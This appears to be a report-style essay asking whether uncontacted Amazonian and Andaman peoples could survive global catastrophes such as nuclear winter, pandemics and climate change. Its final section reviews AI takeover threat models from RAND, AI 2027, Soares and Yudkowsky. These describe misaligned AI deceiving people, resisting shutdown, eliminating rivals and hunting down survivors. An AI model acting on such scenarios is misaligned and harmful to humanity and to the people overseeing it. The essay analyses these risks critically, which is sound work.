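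Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Brazilian government rejects calls for forced contact with isolated Amazonian tribes* (2016) quotes a letter in which 18 field specialists at Brazil's FUNAI made a similar point. They wrote that "there is never absolute control in contact situations" and recalled the losses that followed Brazil's own contacts in the 1970s and 1980s.

Evidence that isolated groups can grow also comes from José Carlos Meirelles, who spent decades guarding their land for the Brazilian government. He told Survival International in 2010 that 20 years of monitoring had shown their population increasing. Meirelles worked in Acre, where Walker and colleagues found their one growing group, so both may be describing the same people. If so, the best evidence of growth comes from a place where the state kept outsiders away. But two of the groups without clear growth live in the Javari Valley,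 which Brazil has also recognised as Indigenous territory. Legal protection may not be enough if intruders still get in, and a group that has lost most of its people may stay small for a long time even in a safe forest.

On the evidence, Walker and Hill are right that many groups are too small to be secure. But contact may not be safer, because its safety depends on a state staying committed for decades. Even if contact offered better medical odds, that would not settle who has the right to choose. The American Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the Organization of American States adopted in 2016, recognises the right to remain in isolation. Isolated peoples can end their isolation whenever they wish, but they cannot undo contact if the contact team infects them with measles.

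### The ten-year forecast

Loggers, miners and drug gangs are the most widespread threats to uncontacted peoples. Agribusiness, much of it cattle ranching, threatens more than 20% of the groups, and government-backed infrastructure directly threatens at least 38 of them. These threats tend to arrive together. In CBS News' *Half of uncontacted Indigenous tribes "could be wiped out" in 10 years*, Fiona Watson, research director at Survival, says the highways built by Brazil's military dictatorship attracted loggers and ranchers, who brought gunmen and disease. Missionaries can get help from the state. Under President Bolsonaro, an evangelical pastor ran the government unit for isolated peoples and had access to the coordinates of their land.

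Survival International's forecast of extinction within ten years covers more than 90 groups, almost half the total, and applies only if present threats continue. The survey's annex explains how researchers assessed the threats to each group but not how they estimated when a group would die out. Past predictions of this kind have failed. Some people expected no uncontacted peoples to survive into the twenty-first century, but outsiders now know of more groups than ever.

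The forecast is still plausible for many groups, because legal protection is slow. In six cases from Brazil and Peru that Survival lists, full recognition of a territory took between 18 and 41 years. At least 83 peoples and groups have no recognised or protected territory. Brazil does better than most countries, but Oliveira reports that eight of its records of isolated groups come from places with no protection.

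If 90 groups disappeared and each remaining group's independent risk stayed at 95%, the chance that no group survives a catastrophe would rise a hundredfold, from the earlier 0.004% to 0.4%. If only about 24 groups are large enough to continue, losing half of them would raise that chance from 29% to 54%.

### The threats in 2026

In late October 2026, Peru's government refused to enlarge the Madre de Dios Territorial Reserve, where many of the Mashco Piro live. It had refused before, according to Delfino (2026) in *Perú*. *Peru's move to reconsider protections for uncontacted Mashco Piro raises fears* (Grattan, 2026) describes the decision more mildly, as a reconsideration of protections. Eusebio Rios Iviche, vice-president of the Indigenous organisation FENAMAD, warned that the decision could undo years of work and bring more encounters with outsiders. The Mashco Piro are the largest known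 uncontacted people, so the loss of their land would weaken the case for long-term survival more than the loss of several very small groups.

A month earlier, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had heard claims that Peru violated the rights of the Mashco Piro, Yora and Amahuaca, partly by failing to keep loggers off their land, as Mongabay's *Peru faces hearing over threats to uncontacted Indigenous groups in the Amazon* (2026) reports. In an earlier case, the court found that Ecuador had failed to protect the Tagaeri and Taromenane. The Peruvian case has been slow, since the Inter-American Commission first demanded protection for the same three peoples in 2007.

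About 20 uncontacted Awá, including children, approached a Brazilian village in November 2026. ABC News' *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous people in Brazil raises concerns over safety* (2026) reports that they apparently asked a government team for yams. Loggers and hunters have been invading their territory for decades, but nobody knows whether hunger, fear or something else brought them out. The government sent health workers and said that a brief meeting did not mean the group had chosen lasting contact. Survival has estimated that about 100 Awá remain uncontacted, so one person with influenza at the meeting could have exposed about a fifth of them.

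On Halmahera, in Indonesia, nickel mines are destroying forest where the Hongana Manyawa live. The German chemical company BASF abandoned a $2.6 billion nickel-processing project there in 2024, but other companies continued to mine, and Indonesia has no policy to protect uncontacted peoples. On Great Nicobar, the Indian government plans a port, a city and a military base on the land of the Shompen, although it warned against a major port in its 2015 policy on them. Both peoples are particularly important to the idea that isolated groups would not all share the same fate, because they live far from Amazonia and would escape a disaster confined to it.

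### If industry stopped

A catastrophe that ended long-distance trade would remove most of these pressures, because the buyers would be gone. Something similar happened once before, with Amazonian rubber. Oliveira quotes the anthropologist Glenn Shepard, who dates the worst of the rubber trade's violence to between 1895 and 1912. Rubber from Asian plantations then undercut the Amazonian trade, and many of the traders left.

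A global catastrophe could leave whole cities hungry, which the end of the rubber boom did not. The Amazon basin now has more than 30 million inhabitants. If a disaster killed 99% of them, the 300,000 survivors would still outnumber all the world's uncontacted people by about thirty to one. Most would probably stay near farmland, rivers and stores of food, since people without local knowledge tend to starve in the forest. Those who did enter the forest would follow the roads and rivers that loggers and miners use now, and some would have guns. Watson points out that bows and arrows are no match for guns, at least until the ammunition runs out.

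Government protection would also end, because guards need fuel and wages just as loggers do. Indigenous patrols might last longer because their members live nearby and are also defending their own land, but those members would have families to feed. Some neighbours might become rivals. The growing group in Acre lives between two contacted peoples who already fear its raids, and a shortage of tools and food could make those conflicts worse.

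How much violence isolated peoples faced from outsiders would depend on how fast the catastrophe unfolded and how many people survived it. If nearly everyone died within weeks, few would be left to flee into the forest. A collapse that took ten years would be more dangerous for isolated peoples, because guards protecting their land might go unpaid while gold still had buyers and millions of people were looking for land. But humanity's survival would not depend on the isolated groups if so many others were still alive.

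## Would they live through a catastrophe that changed the climate or the living world?

Avoiding strangers protects a group from harm that people carry, such as influenza or guns, but not from harm that comes through the air, the water or the food chain. A war, an asteroid or an AI system that altered the environment could all cause harm of this kind. Soot from a burning city, for example, can darken the sky over isolated groups far away. Survival then depends on how far away the source is and whether people can still find food.

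### Less light and less rain

Nuclear winter is the cooling that could follow a war in which many cities burn. Soot from the fires absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, so it rises into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. The ground gets less light and cools, so less water evaporates and less rain falls. The lost rain may be more dangerous to a tropical forest than the cold.

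Mills and colleagues (2014) simulated a war in which India and Pakistan each use 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs. Toon and colleagues (2019) simulated a larger war between the same countries, in which 250 bombs hit cities. *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) simulates a war between the two largest nuclear powers.

| Simulation | Soot (million tonnes) | Greatest global cooling | Greatest loss of global rainfall |
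|---|---|---|---|
| Mills and colleagues | 5 | 1.6 °C | 9% |
| Toon and colleagues | 16–37 | 1.25–6.5 °C | 15–30% |
| Coupe and colleagues | 150 | about 9 °C | 58% |

The effects last about a decade or longer. In the largest war, sunlight at the surface stays below 40% of normal for three years and takes about ten years to recover.

Even the smallest war dries the tropics. Mills and colleagues found that annual rainfall fell by 20% to 80% in the Asian monsoon region and by similarly large proportions in Amazonia. Their rainfall map covers June to August, the dry season in southern Amazonia, so a large percentage drop there may be a small amount of water. But this is also the fire season. In two of their three model runs, Amazon fires released 42% to 46% more carbon over the first eight years. In the third, the increase was 13%, which is within ordinary variation.

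In the larger war between India and Pakistan, rain almost stops over India. Plant growth falls very sharply in tropical South America, Southeast Asia and Indonesia, which governs western New Guinea. After the war between the United States and Russia, the Asian summer monsoon fails for at least seven years, and the Pacific stays in an El Niño-like state for about as long. Ordinary El Niños tend to bring drought to New Guinea and northern Amazonia and a weak monsoon to India.

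Amazonia, New Guinea and the Bay of Bengal would therefore all suffer at once, and the distance between the groups would offer little protection.

The three simulations agree on the direction of change, but they are not independent. Toon and the climatologist Alan Robock worked on all of them, and all use versions of the same climate model. Coupe and colleagues also compared their results with an older NASA model, in which global rainfall fell by 47%, compared with 58% in their own.

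Researchers disagree mainly about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. The Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* explains that they have to work this out in steps, from the explosion to the fire to the rising soot. Jon Reisner and colleagues simulated the fire from one 15-kiloton bomb and found that too little smoke rose high enough to change the climate widely. Toon and colleagues object that the simulated bomb fell on a thinly built area about 8 km from the centre of Atlanta, with about a tenth as much fuel per square metre as the sparsest district in their own scenario. That scenario assumes that a firestorm burns everything in its path, which they say is an upper limit. The true effect could well be smaller than the table suggests.

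### Would the forest still feed people?

*Extinction of the human species* cites the best-known famine estimates, which are more than 2 billion deaths after a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. These estimates come from models of crops, livestock and sea fishing. Existential Crunch's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* describes other research that adds the loss of trade, fertiliser and pesticides, and *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* uses maize to represent crops in general. None of this work covers people who hunt peccaries and gather palm fruit. Winstead and Jacobson, in *Forest Resource Availability after Nuclear War or Other Sun-Blocking Catastrophes*, note that few studies have focused on what forests would provide in a nuclear winter. Any estimate for foragers therefore has to be inferred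 from climate models and ecology.

The size of the drop in rainfall would matter most. Much of Amazonia gets roughly 2,200 mm of rain a year, and evaporation and the trees return a little over half of it to the air. If dim light and cold halved that amount to 600 mm, a forest that lost 50% of its rainfall would still receive 1,100 mm, more than it returned to the air. With a 90% loss, it would receive only 220 mm and would dry out within a few years.

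*Food resilience in a dark catastrophe* (Winstead and Jacobson, 2022) examines which wild tropical plants people could eat after a sun-blocking disaster. SpaceWar's summary of the work, *How would a nuclear winter impact food production*, gives a loss of 90% for the Amazon and Congo forests and says it could last several years. Penn State's own version, *How would nuclear winter impact food production*, reports that few tropical food plants tolerate both drought and shade.

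In the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a committee of American scientists is less certain that plants at low latitudes would suffer. Cooling reduces both the rain plants receive and the water they lose, and the balance varies from place to place. In some simulations of regional wars, plants grow more in parts of the Amazon basin. The committee warns that ecologists have built most of their models to study slow warming and know much less about sudden cold.

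Hunters depend on fruit even when they eat meat, because much of their game eats fruit. In 1970 the fruit crop failed on Barro Colorado Island in Panama after unseasonable rain, and the ecologist Robin Foster recorded widespread starvation among the forest's mammals. A nuclear winter could cause failures like this across a whole continent for several years. Hunting might be easy for the first few months, while animals were weak and roaming for food, and then yield very little.

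Gardeners would have a food reserve, since manioc tolerates drought and keeps in the ground for a year or more. Cold would be harder on their bananas, which stop growing at about 14 °C. The lowland Amazon averages around 26 °C, so 5 °C of cooling would slow a garden without killing it, while 9 °C would bring the average down to 17 °C and many nights below 14 °C. Gardens would probably fail first in the south-west of the basin, where winds from the south already lower the temperature to between 10 and 15 °C for a few days in most winters.

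Fish might be easy to catch at first in shrunken rivers. But many Amazonian fish feed in the flooded forest, and several years of low floods would leave fewer young fish. According to the National Academies, nobody has modelled what a nuclear war would do to rivers and lakes. After large wildfires elsewhere, rain has washed soil and ash into the water, where they block light and can cause toxic algal blooms.

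Low population density would help some groups. The Mashco Piro have more than 30 square kilometres of territory per person. If wild food fell by two-thirds, each person would still have as much food as 10 square kilometres normally provide, though people would have to walk much further to collect it. A group of 25 surrounded by ranches could not go further for food.

The Sentinelese could turn to the sea for food if their forest provided less. The Andaman Islands get about 3,000 mm of rain a year, and an 80% loss would leave them with about 600 mm, roughly what London gets. That would be plenty to drink but too little for a rainforest, so pigs, honey and fruit would become scarce. The sea would change less. In simulations by Toon and colleagues, the land cooled by an average of about 4 to 8 °C but the sea surface by only 1 to almost 3 °C, and plant growth in the oceans fell by 10% to 20%.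 In a 1980s international review, SCOPE, a scientific committee on the environment, similarly expected up to 15 °C of cooling in tropical interiors but no more than about 5 °C on small tropical islands.

Corals may do worse than fish. The National Academies cite a simulation in which changes in seawater chemistry could dissolve coral skeletons in the western Pacific and the Caribbean. Ultraviolet light would also increase by 10% to 20%, starting about eight years after a large war, when the soot had cleared but the ozone layer had not recovered. People who fish in an open lagoon would be exposed to it all day.

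A regional war would probably cause years of hunger for most uncontacted peoples but not wipe them all out. After a war between the United States and Russia, the forest groups would have poor prospects if rainfall fell by anything like 90%. Humanity's survival would be unlikely to depend on them, however, because even with 5 billion deaths, about 3 billion people would be alive, and Rodriguez expects farming to remain possible in parts of the Southern Hemisphere.

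Those survivors could also endanger isolated peoples. The National Academies suggest that people who lost northern cropland to the cold might clear tropical forest to replace it. Isolated peoples would then be harmed first through the air and later by other people.

If a disaster killed almost everybody else, the outlook would be much worse. Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, not counting any damage to the climate. The world's roughly 10,000 uncontacted people would be near the bottom of that range.

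### Fallout

Radioactive fallout is heaviest near the explosions. A bomb that bursts at ground level draws soil into the fireball, where radioactive particles stick to the dust. Toon and colleagues expect most of this dust to fall within a few days, while it is still very dangerous.

Radiation from fallout fades quickly at first. By a common rule of thumb, the dose rate falls tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. If the dust took two days to cross 1,500 km of sea, its radiation would have fallen to about 1% of the level one hour after the blast, and the dust would also have spread out. This matters mainly for the Sentinelese and the Shompen, because their islands belong to India, which has nuclear weapons, while no country in South America does.

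The University of Exeter's *Nuclear war at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* reports simulations in which even a small regional war spread radioactive material far beyond the places where the bombs exploded. Long-lived caesium is a particular problem for people who live on wild food. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, lichens took it up, reindeer ate the lichens, and Sámi herders in Scandinavia had to throw away much of their meat. Officials tested the herders' meat, but an isolated people would have no such warning. Rodriguez expects fallout to add to the deaths after a nuclear war, but not to kill everyone or reduce fertility enough to threaten extinction.

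### Eruptions and asteroids

Volcanoes cool the climate mainly with sulphate particles, which reflect sunlight. These particles absorb little heat, so they do not rise as soot does, and they usually fall out of the stratosphere in about a year. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the world by about 0.5 °C.

Toba, in Sumatra, erupted about 74,000 years ago, in the largest eruption since *Homo sapiens* appeared. In 1998 the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose argued that it caused a volcanic winter that left perhaps 10,000 people or fewer alive, which would explain why humans have so little genetic variety. But there are other possible causes, such as the small number of people who left Africa. Archaeologists have found similar stone tools above and below the Toba ash in southern India. In 2018 Chad Yost and colleagues examined plant remains and charcoal from the bed of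 Lake Malawi, in East Africa, and found little sign that the eruption had changed the vegetation. *Extinction of the human species* calls it unlikely that Toba came close to wiping people out.

The dispute concerns humanity as a whole, but a people living near the volcano could have died out without leaving a trace in either kind of evidence. Toba lies across the sea from the Nicobar Islands, so another eruption of that size there could bury the Shompen's forest in ash while giving Amazonia a few cool, dry years. Distance between the groups would therefore help more than it would in a nuclear winter. Estimates of how often such eruptions happen range from once in 60,000 years to once in 6 million.

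A medium-sized asteroid impact would affect the climate much as a nuclear war would. *Climatic and ecological responses to Bennu-type asteroid collisions* describes simulated impacts by asteroids 465 to 739 metres across. In the worst case, the world cooled by 4 °C, rainfall dropped by 15%, and plant growth fell by 36% on land and 25% in the sea. The cold and drought lasted more than four years.

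The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was about 10 km across. *Global climate change driven by soot at the K-Pg boundary* simulated the climate if the impact put 500 to 2,600 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. In these simulations, land was 6 to 18 °C cooler and received 45% to 85% less rain for two to five years. Toon and colleagues cite a far higher estimate of about 15,000 million tonnes of soot, which would have caused near-total darkness.

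Models also differ on the effect of a given amount of soot. In the dinosaur simulation, 500 million tonnes of soot reduced sunlight by 50% to 60%. Coupe and colleagues found a reduction of 60% to 70% with less than a third as much soot. This is a reason to be cautious about the exact figures in all these studies, including those on nuclear winter.

Almost no land animal heavier than about 25 kg survived the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. Freshwater animals did better, probably because many lived on dead matter washed into the water, so fishing might outlast hunting. Scholars disagree about whether any people would survive a similar impact today. Humanity is very unlikely to end this way. Ord puts the chance that an asteroid more than 1 km across hits the Earth in the next century at 1 in 120,000.

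### A hotter Amazon and a higher sea

Ordinary climate change is far more likely than any of these disasters, and it is already damaging the places where isolated peoples live. *Carbon dioxide responses shape estimates of Amazon forest vulnerability under solar geoengineering* (2026) compares five climate models, in which the Amazon warms by an average of 5.49 °C between the present and the 2090s if emissions are very high. Few researchers now expect emissions that high, but even half that warming would make it harder to hunt through the middle of the day.

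In the same models, spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere closed about 96% of the gap in Amazon temperature between the very high and the moderate emissions pathways, but only 62% of the gap in dry-season length and 30% of the gap in rainfall. If industry collapsed, the spraying would stop, the particles would fall out within a year or two, and most of the suppressed warming would return.

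Heat, drought, fire and clearing reinforce one another. An undisturbed rainforest is usually too damp to burn, but drought dries it out, as do the sun and wind that logging lets in. Trees in the Amazon also release water vapour, which winds carry west, where it falls as rain. Clearing forest for a ranch in the eastern Amazon can therefore reduce the rain that reaches uncontacted peoples a thousand kilometres away.

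People have cleared about a sixth of the Amazon forest. In 2018 the ecologist Thomas Lovejoy and the climate scientist Carlos Nobre suggested that losing 20% to 25% could turn much of the rest into savanna. Other researchers doubt that the whole basin has a single threshold.

The Amazon drought of 2023 and 2024 brought the Rio Negro at Manaus to its lowest recorded levels. In Brazil's Lake Tefé, the water reached about 39 °C and more than 150 river dolphins died. A mobile people can leave a stream that is drying up only if there is still forest to move into.

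The 2004 earthquake reduced the threat of sea-level rise to the Sentinelese by lifting the sea floor around their island. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change expects the sea to rise by roughly 0.3 to 1 metre by 2100, which is less than the uplift. The rising water might restore some of the shallow lagoon they lost to the uplift, though warmer water could kill the corals. The same earthquake lowered the southern tip of Great Nicobar by several metres, but the island's Shompen live mostly inland, so the planned port is a greater danger to them than the sea.

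*Extinction of the human species* reports that Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill think climate change is very unlikely to cause human extinction directly, while Luke Kemp and colleagues call the worst cases "dangerously unexplored". Either way, uncontacted peoples are poorly placed to be the last survivors, because a slow rise in temperature could ruin the Amazon while billions of people went on living in cooler countries.

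### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has yet made, would be built from the opposite forms. In 2024 a group of leading biologists, including Kate Adamala, called for a halt to research aimed at making one.

Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and the group thinks the immune systems of people, animals and plants would often fail to recognise mirror-image microbes. The predators that limit ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack mirror bacteria, which could then spread through soil, water and wildlife and cause lethal infections.

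If the warning is right, avoiding people would at best delay the harm, because animals, wind or water might also carry the infection. It could also attack the plants and animals that isolated peoples live on. Isolated peoples are usually thought to have an advantage because they don't depend on outside technology, but in this case people with sealed buildings, filtered air and stored food might survive longer. An ocean could slow the spread to a small island, but birds could still carry the infection there.

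The evidence is theoretical because nobody can safely test the whole chain of events. It rests on how known molecules and immune systems behave. It is unclear how well a mirror-image organism would grow where much of the available food has the wrong handedness. Later discussion has also covered how much related research to restrict, since mirror-image molecules are not alive and some could be useful as medicines. The case matters for isolated peoples because such an organism could harm both them and everyone else without relying on human contact to spread.

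### The catastrophes compared

In this table, isolation means avoiding other people, not living far from the disaster.

| Catastrophe | Route of harm | Does isolation help? | Does self-sufficiency help? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic spread by people | Infected visitors or neighbours | Yes, unless the disease gets in | Only if enough people stay well | Strong for past epidemics, weak for a new disease |
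| Collapse of trade and industry | Lost goods, displaced people | Partly | Yes, greatly | Fairly strong |
| Regional nuclear war | Less rain, cooler air, more fire | No | Yes, while wild food lasts | Moderate for climate, weak for foragers |
| War between the United States and Russia | Darkness, cold, severe drought | No | Little if the forest dries out | Moderate for climate, weak for foragers |
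| Fallout | Air, rain and wild food | No, though distance does | No, since wild food can be contaminated | Strong for the physics, weak for doses |
| Eruption on the scale of Toba | Ash nearby, cooling elsewhere | No, though distance does | Probably, outside the ash | Moderate, from archaeology and lake beds |
| Asteroid about 0.5 km across | Dust, cold, less plant growth | No | Partly | Moderate, from models |
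| Asteroid about 10 km across | Darkness, cold, loss of most food | No | Little | Strong that animals died out, weak for people |
| Warming and Amazon forest loss | Heat, drought, fire, clearing | No, except against intruders | No, since it depends on the forest | Strong for warming, moderate for forest loss |
| Sea-level rise on a small island | Flooding, changes to the reef | No | Partly | Strong for the rise, weak for local effects |
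| Mirror bacteria | Soil, water, plants and animals | It might delay the harm | No, if wild food is infected | Theoretical |

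## Would separation protect them from a catastrophe caused by AI?

An AI system could help cause a pandemic, a war or a change in the climate. Separation would protect isolated peoples from these about as well as it would if people or nature had caused them. But unlike an asteroid, an AI system might keep acting after the catastrophe, and if it had a reason to kill the isolated peoples who survived, it could try again.

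In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said publicly that AI might kill off humanity within ten years. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports the warning and describes two ways experts fear this could happen: people could use very powerful AI as a weapon, or they could lose control of it. The second danger comes from misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject.

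In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) classify AI disasters by who, if anyone, intends the killing: a state, an institution, an individual or the AI system itself. They define omnicide as the death of "all or almost all humans". Uncontacted people make up only about one in 800,000 of the world's population, so a disaster could fit this definition even if all of them survived.

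Whether isolated peoples survived would depend mostly on what the AI system did after the initial catastrophe. It might do nothing more, seek out everyone left, or ignore the survivors but remake the land, air or climate for other purposes. It might also take control without killing most people.

### One disaster and no follow-up

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, looked for ways in which AI could cause human extinction. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team tried to disprove the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The team asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try,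 and a collapse with survivors did not count.

The team examined nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the planet. It found no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, people live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less soot than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Forest peoples could still face years of drought, so the finding is less reassuring for them than for humanity as a whole.

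Disease was harder to dismiss. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, says the team could neither determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out. Vermeer is more worried, writing that people could probably be infected with something close to 100% lethal. In both accounts, the main obstacle to extinction is that some people are cut off from everyone else. The report says an AI system would have to take "follow-up actions to reach isolated groups" and kill the remaining communities.

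RAND's isolated groups are mostly people who would shut themselves away once they heard about the pandemic. Uncontacted peoples are in a better position because they are already isolated. If an infection spread for weeks before anyone fell ill, a town that closed its roads at the first news might already have cases, while a group that had met no outsiders that month would not. Whoever spread the disease elsewhere would also have to get it to that group, through neighbours or intruders.

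RAND's third scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. RAND concluded that releasing enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable, though it was unclear what AI would add to a plot that people could attempt without it. Avoiding outsiders and living off the forest would not help isolated peoples survive this.

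An epidemic would have to be extraordinarily lethal for humanity's survival to depend on uncontacted peoples. A disease as deadly as Rodriguez's worst case would still leave about 800,000 people alive. One that killed 99.9999% of people would leave about 8,000, fewer than the roughly 10,000 uncontacted people who might have escaped it. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could revive the species. No single uncontacted people is that large, although the largest would be big enough under Rodriguez's range of 100 to 1,000.

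The report also considers disasters in combination. A small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, and someone bent on extinction might use several methods together. This matters for isolated peoples because different strengths protect them from different disasters. If a group had a 50% chance of escaping a pandemic and an independent 30% chance of living through a severe drought, its chance of surviving both would be 15%.

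Some AI disasters would involve no intent to kill the survivors. In one scenario from Critch and Tsimerman, states let automated weapons decide when to retaliate, and a series of border violations escalates into a world war that kills almost everyone. Nobody in that war would have a reason to attack the Mashco Piro, but they would still be exposed to smoke, drought and fleeing people, as in any other large war.

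### What an AI system would need to go further

RAND lists four things that an AI system would need to cause extinction:

1. the goal of causing it
2. control of the physical systems that do the harm
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help and do not notice in time
4. the ability to keep working when no people are left to maintain it

The team concluded that an attempt would fail if any of these were missing. Vermeer still thinks someone could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

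The fourth requirement matters most to isolated peoples, since they would be among the last people alive. Computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts. According to the report, once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". An AI system that killed nearly everyone before it could do their work might therefore stop working before it reached people in the most remote forests.

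Robots could eventually remove this obstacle, but as of late 2026 they are a long way from doing so. Carmakers have tested humanoid robots on simple factory tasks, which are much easier than keeping a power station running.

A robot that completed each step of a repair 95% of the time and couldn't correct its mistakes would finish a 50-step repair about 8% of the time. The 95% is illustrative, and a robot that could try again would do better. But making the robots, chips and spare parts today also takes mines and factories in dozens of countries and millions of workers, so RAND's condition still holds in 2026.

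AI's dependence on human workers may not last, and there are ways around it. An AI system might keep some people alive to do the maintenance, or need to run for only a few months on stored parts. It might also wait. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, AI-run factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028, and the AI system does not turn on people until 2030. Kokotajlo and his colleagues deliberately made the story specific and say they are not attached to its details. But the limits of today's robots are less reassuring if an AI system can wait. A system that can plan an attack on humanity can probably also see that it shouldn't attack before it can do without people.

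The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, objects more broadly in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that RAND had no reason to assume a far more intelligent system would choose one of three methods. It also argues that killing everyone is the wrong test, because conquerors seldom kill all their subjects. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, so control required killing about 0.01% of the population. Once in control, an AI system could cause extinction, if that was its goal, by any means and "over any timespan".

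Isolated peoples could not surrender to an AI ruler they had never heard of, but that would hardly matter, since they could not threaten its rule either. A more serious problem for them is that distance mostly delays a danger, which helps much less when the danger lasts than when it passes, as a fast epidemic does.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the 196 groups had a 1% chance of being destroyed in every year after an AI takeover, independently of the others. About 72 groups would remain after a century and about ten after three centuries. After a thousand years, the chance that any remained would be below 1%. Any yearly risk that never falls will eventually destroy every group, unless the surviving groups grow and split faster than groups are destroyed.

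The Observatory's argument is weaker on whether an AI system would use the time it had. It also assumes the system could stay in control for centuries without breaking down, changing its goals or losing power to a rival.

### A search for every survivor

An AI system might kill people because they could stop it. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that humans would endanger a powerful AI system partly because they could build another one. A second system with different goals might be the only thing on Earth able to defeat the first.

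An AI that wanted to stop people from switching it off or building a rival would have good reason to destroy laboratories, armies and chip factories, but little reason to look for the Sentinelese. They have no electricity and no way to switch off an AI, and nobody now living on North Sentinel Island will build one. The descendants of an isolated people might build computers thousands of years from now, and an AI with very long-term plans could take that into account. But it could monitor them in the meantime and act long before they had built anything.

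If an AI system's goal required every human to die, the number of groups and their lack of power would not matter, because the system could not achieve its goal while anyone was alive. Such a goal might come from a person. Critch and Tsimerman imagine a future in which the wish to destroy humanity becomes more common and AI assistants help small groups act on it. The goal might also come from a rule with no natural limit. In *AI 2027*, one AI system designs its successor to gather power and "eliminate potential threats". Uncontacted peoples might be safe if that meant only large threats, but nobody would be safe if it included anyone who could conceivably become a threat.

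In the scenario's worse ending, the AI system kills most people within hours, mainly because they are in the way of its expansion. Machines then kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines. The scenario does not mention uncontacted peoples. Many isolated groups would probably escape the first attack, because it begins in major cities and relies on infecting almost everyone beforehand. They would then face the same threat from the machines as the sailors, but would not know that anything had happened.

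Beckstead expects refuges to be of little use against runaway AI, which he groups with alien invasion because both involve "very powerful hostile forces" that would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors. He treats this as obvious and gives it only a couple of sentences. His argument is convincing if the system is both extremely capable and hostile to every human, but it hardly addresses a system that is hostile only to people who can interfere with it.

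A search by one AI system with one goal would also threaten every group, so the number of groups would offer little protection. Satellite studies and official registers of isolated groups show that living in a remote place does not keep a group hidden. If a system had the goal of finding every human and the means to do it, the distance between the Amazon and the Andamans would slow it only slightly.

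It is less certain that such an attack would get that far. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that cleanly wiping out humanity would be much harder than the scenario makes it look. He reasons that if AI is powerful enough to cover the prairies with factories, other people's AI systems will be powerful enough to protect buildings and detect new diseases. He estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne infection by a factor of four, immediate testing by a factor of three, and a mild boost to people's immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut the spread by a factor of 18, enough to stop even measles.

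None of these defences would exist in an uncontacted village. Its people would benefit indirectly, because an infection that can't spread in the towns is unlikely to reach them. Buterin also thinks that even an imperfect defence could deter an attack, because an AI system that already held a strong position might not attack if there was a high chance of partial failure.

Buterin's optimism assumes that no single AI system controls all the world's security forces, can disable everyone else's defences at once, or controls what people believe so thoroughly that nobody tries to defend themselves. His argument also applies better to disease than to other weapons. It covers only the initial attack, and if the defences failed and the cities fell, nobody would be left to protect isolated peoples in the forest.

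### Death as a side effect

An AI system could also kill isolated peoples without any interest in them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make indifference central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* sets out its three explicit premises:

- A superintelligent AI system, one far more capable than any human, could destroy humanity if it wanted to.
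- Such a system will almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect.
- All existing plans to prevent this are doomed.

The second premise rests on how developers make these systems. They train an AI system until its behaviour looks right, without choosing or fully understanding the goals it ends up with. Yudkowsky and Soares think those goals will almost certainly be strange and leave out human welfare. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and materials, and people need some of the same resources to live. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that an AI system that did not care about people would put the world's resources to other uses, and people would die as a result.

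The book illustrates this with a story about an AI system called Sable. According to *Book review*, on the site I'd Rather Be Writing, the story ends with the Earth overheating rather than with a coordinated attack. Fusion power plants and factories multiply until the oceans boil and the planet is too hot for people, though not for the machines.

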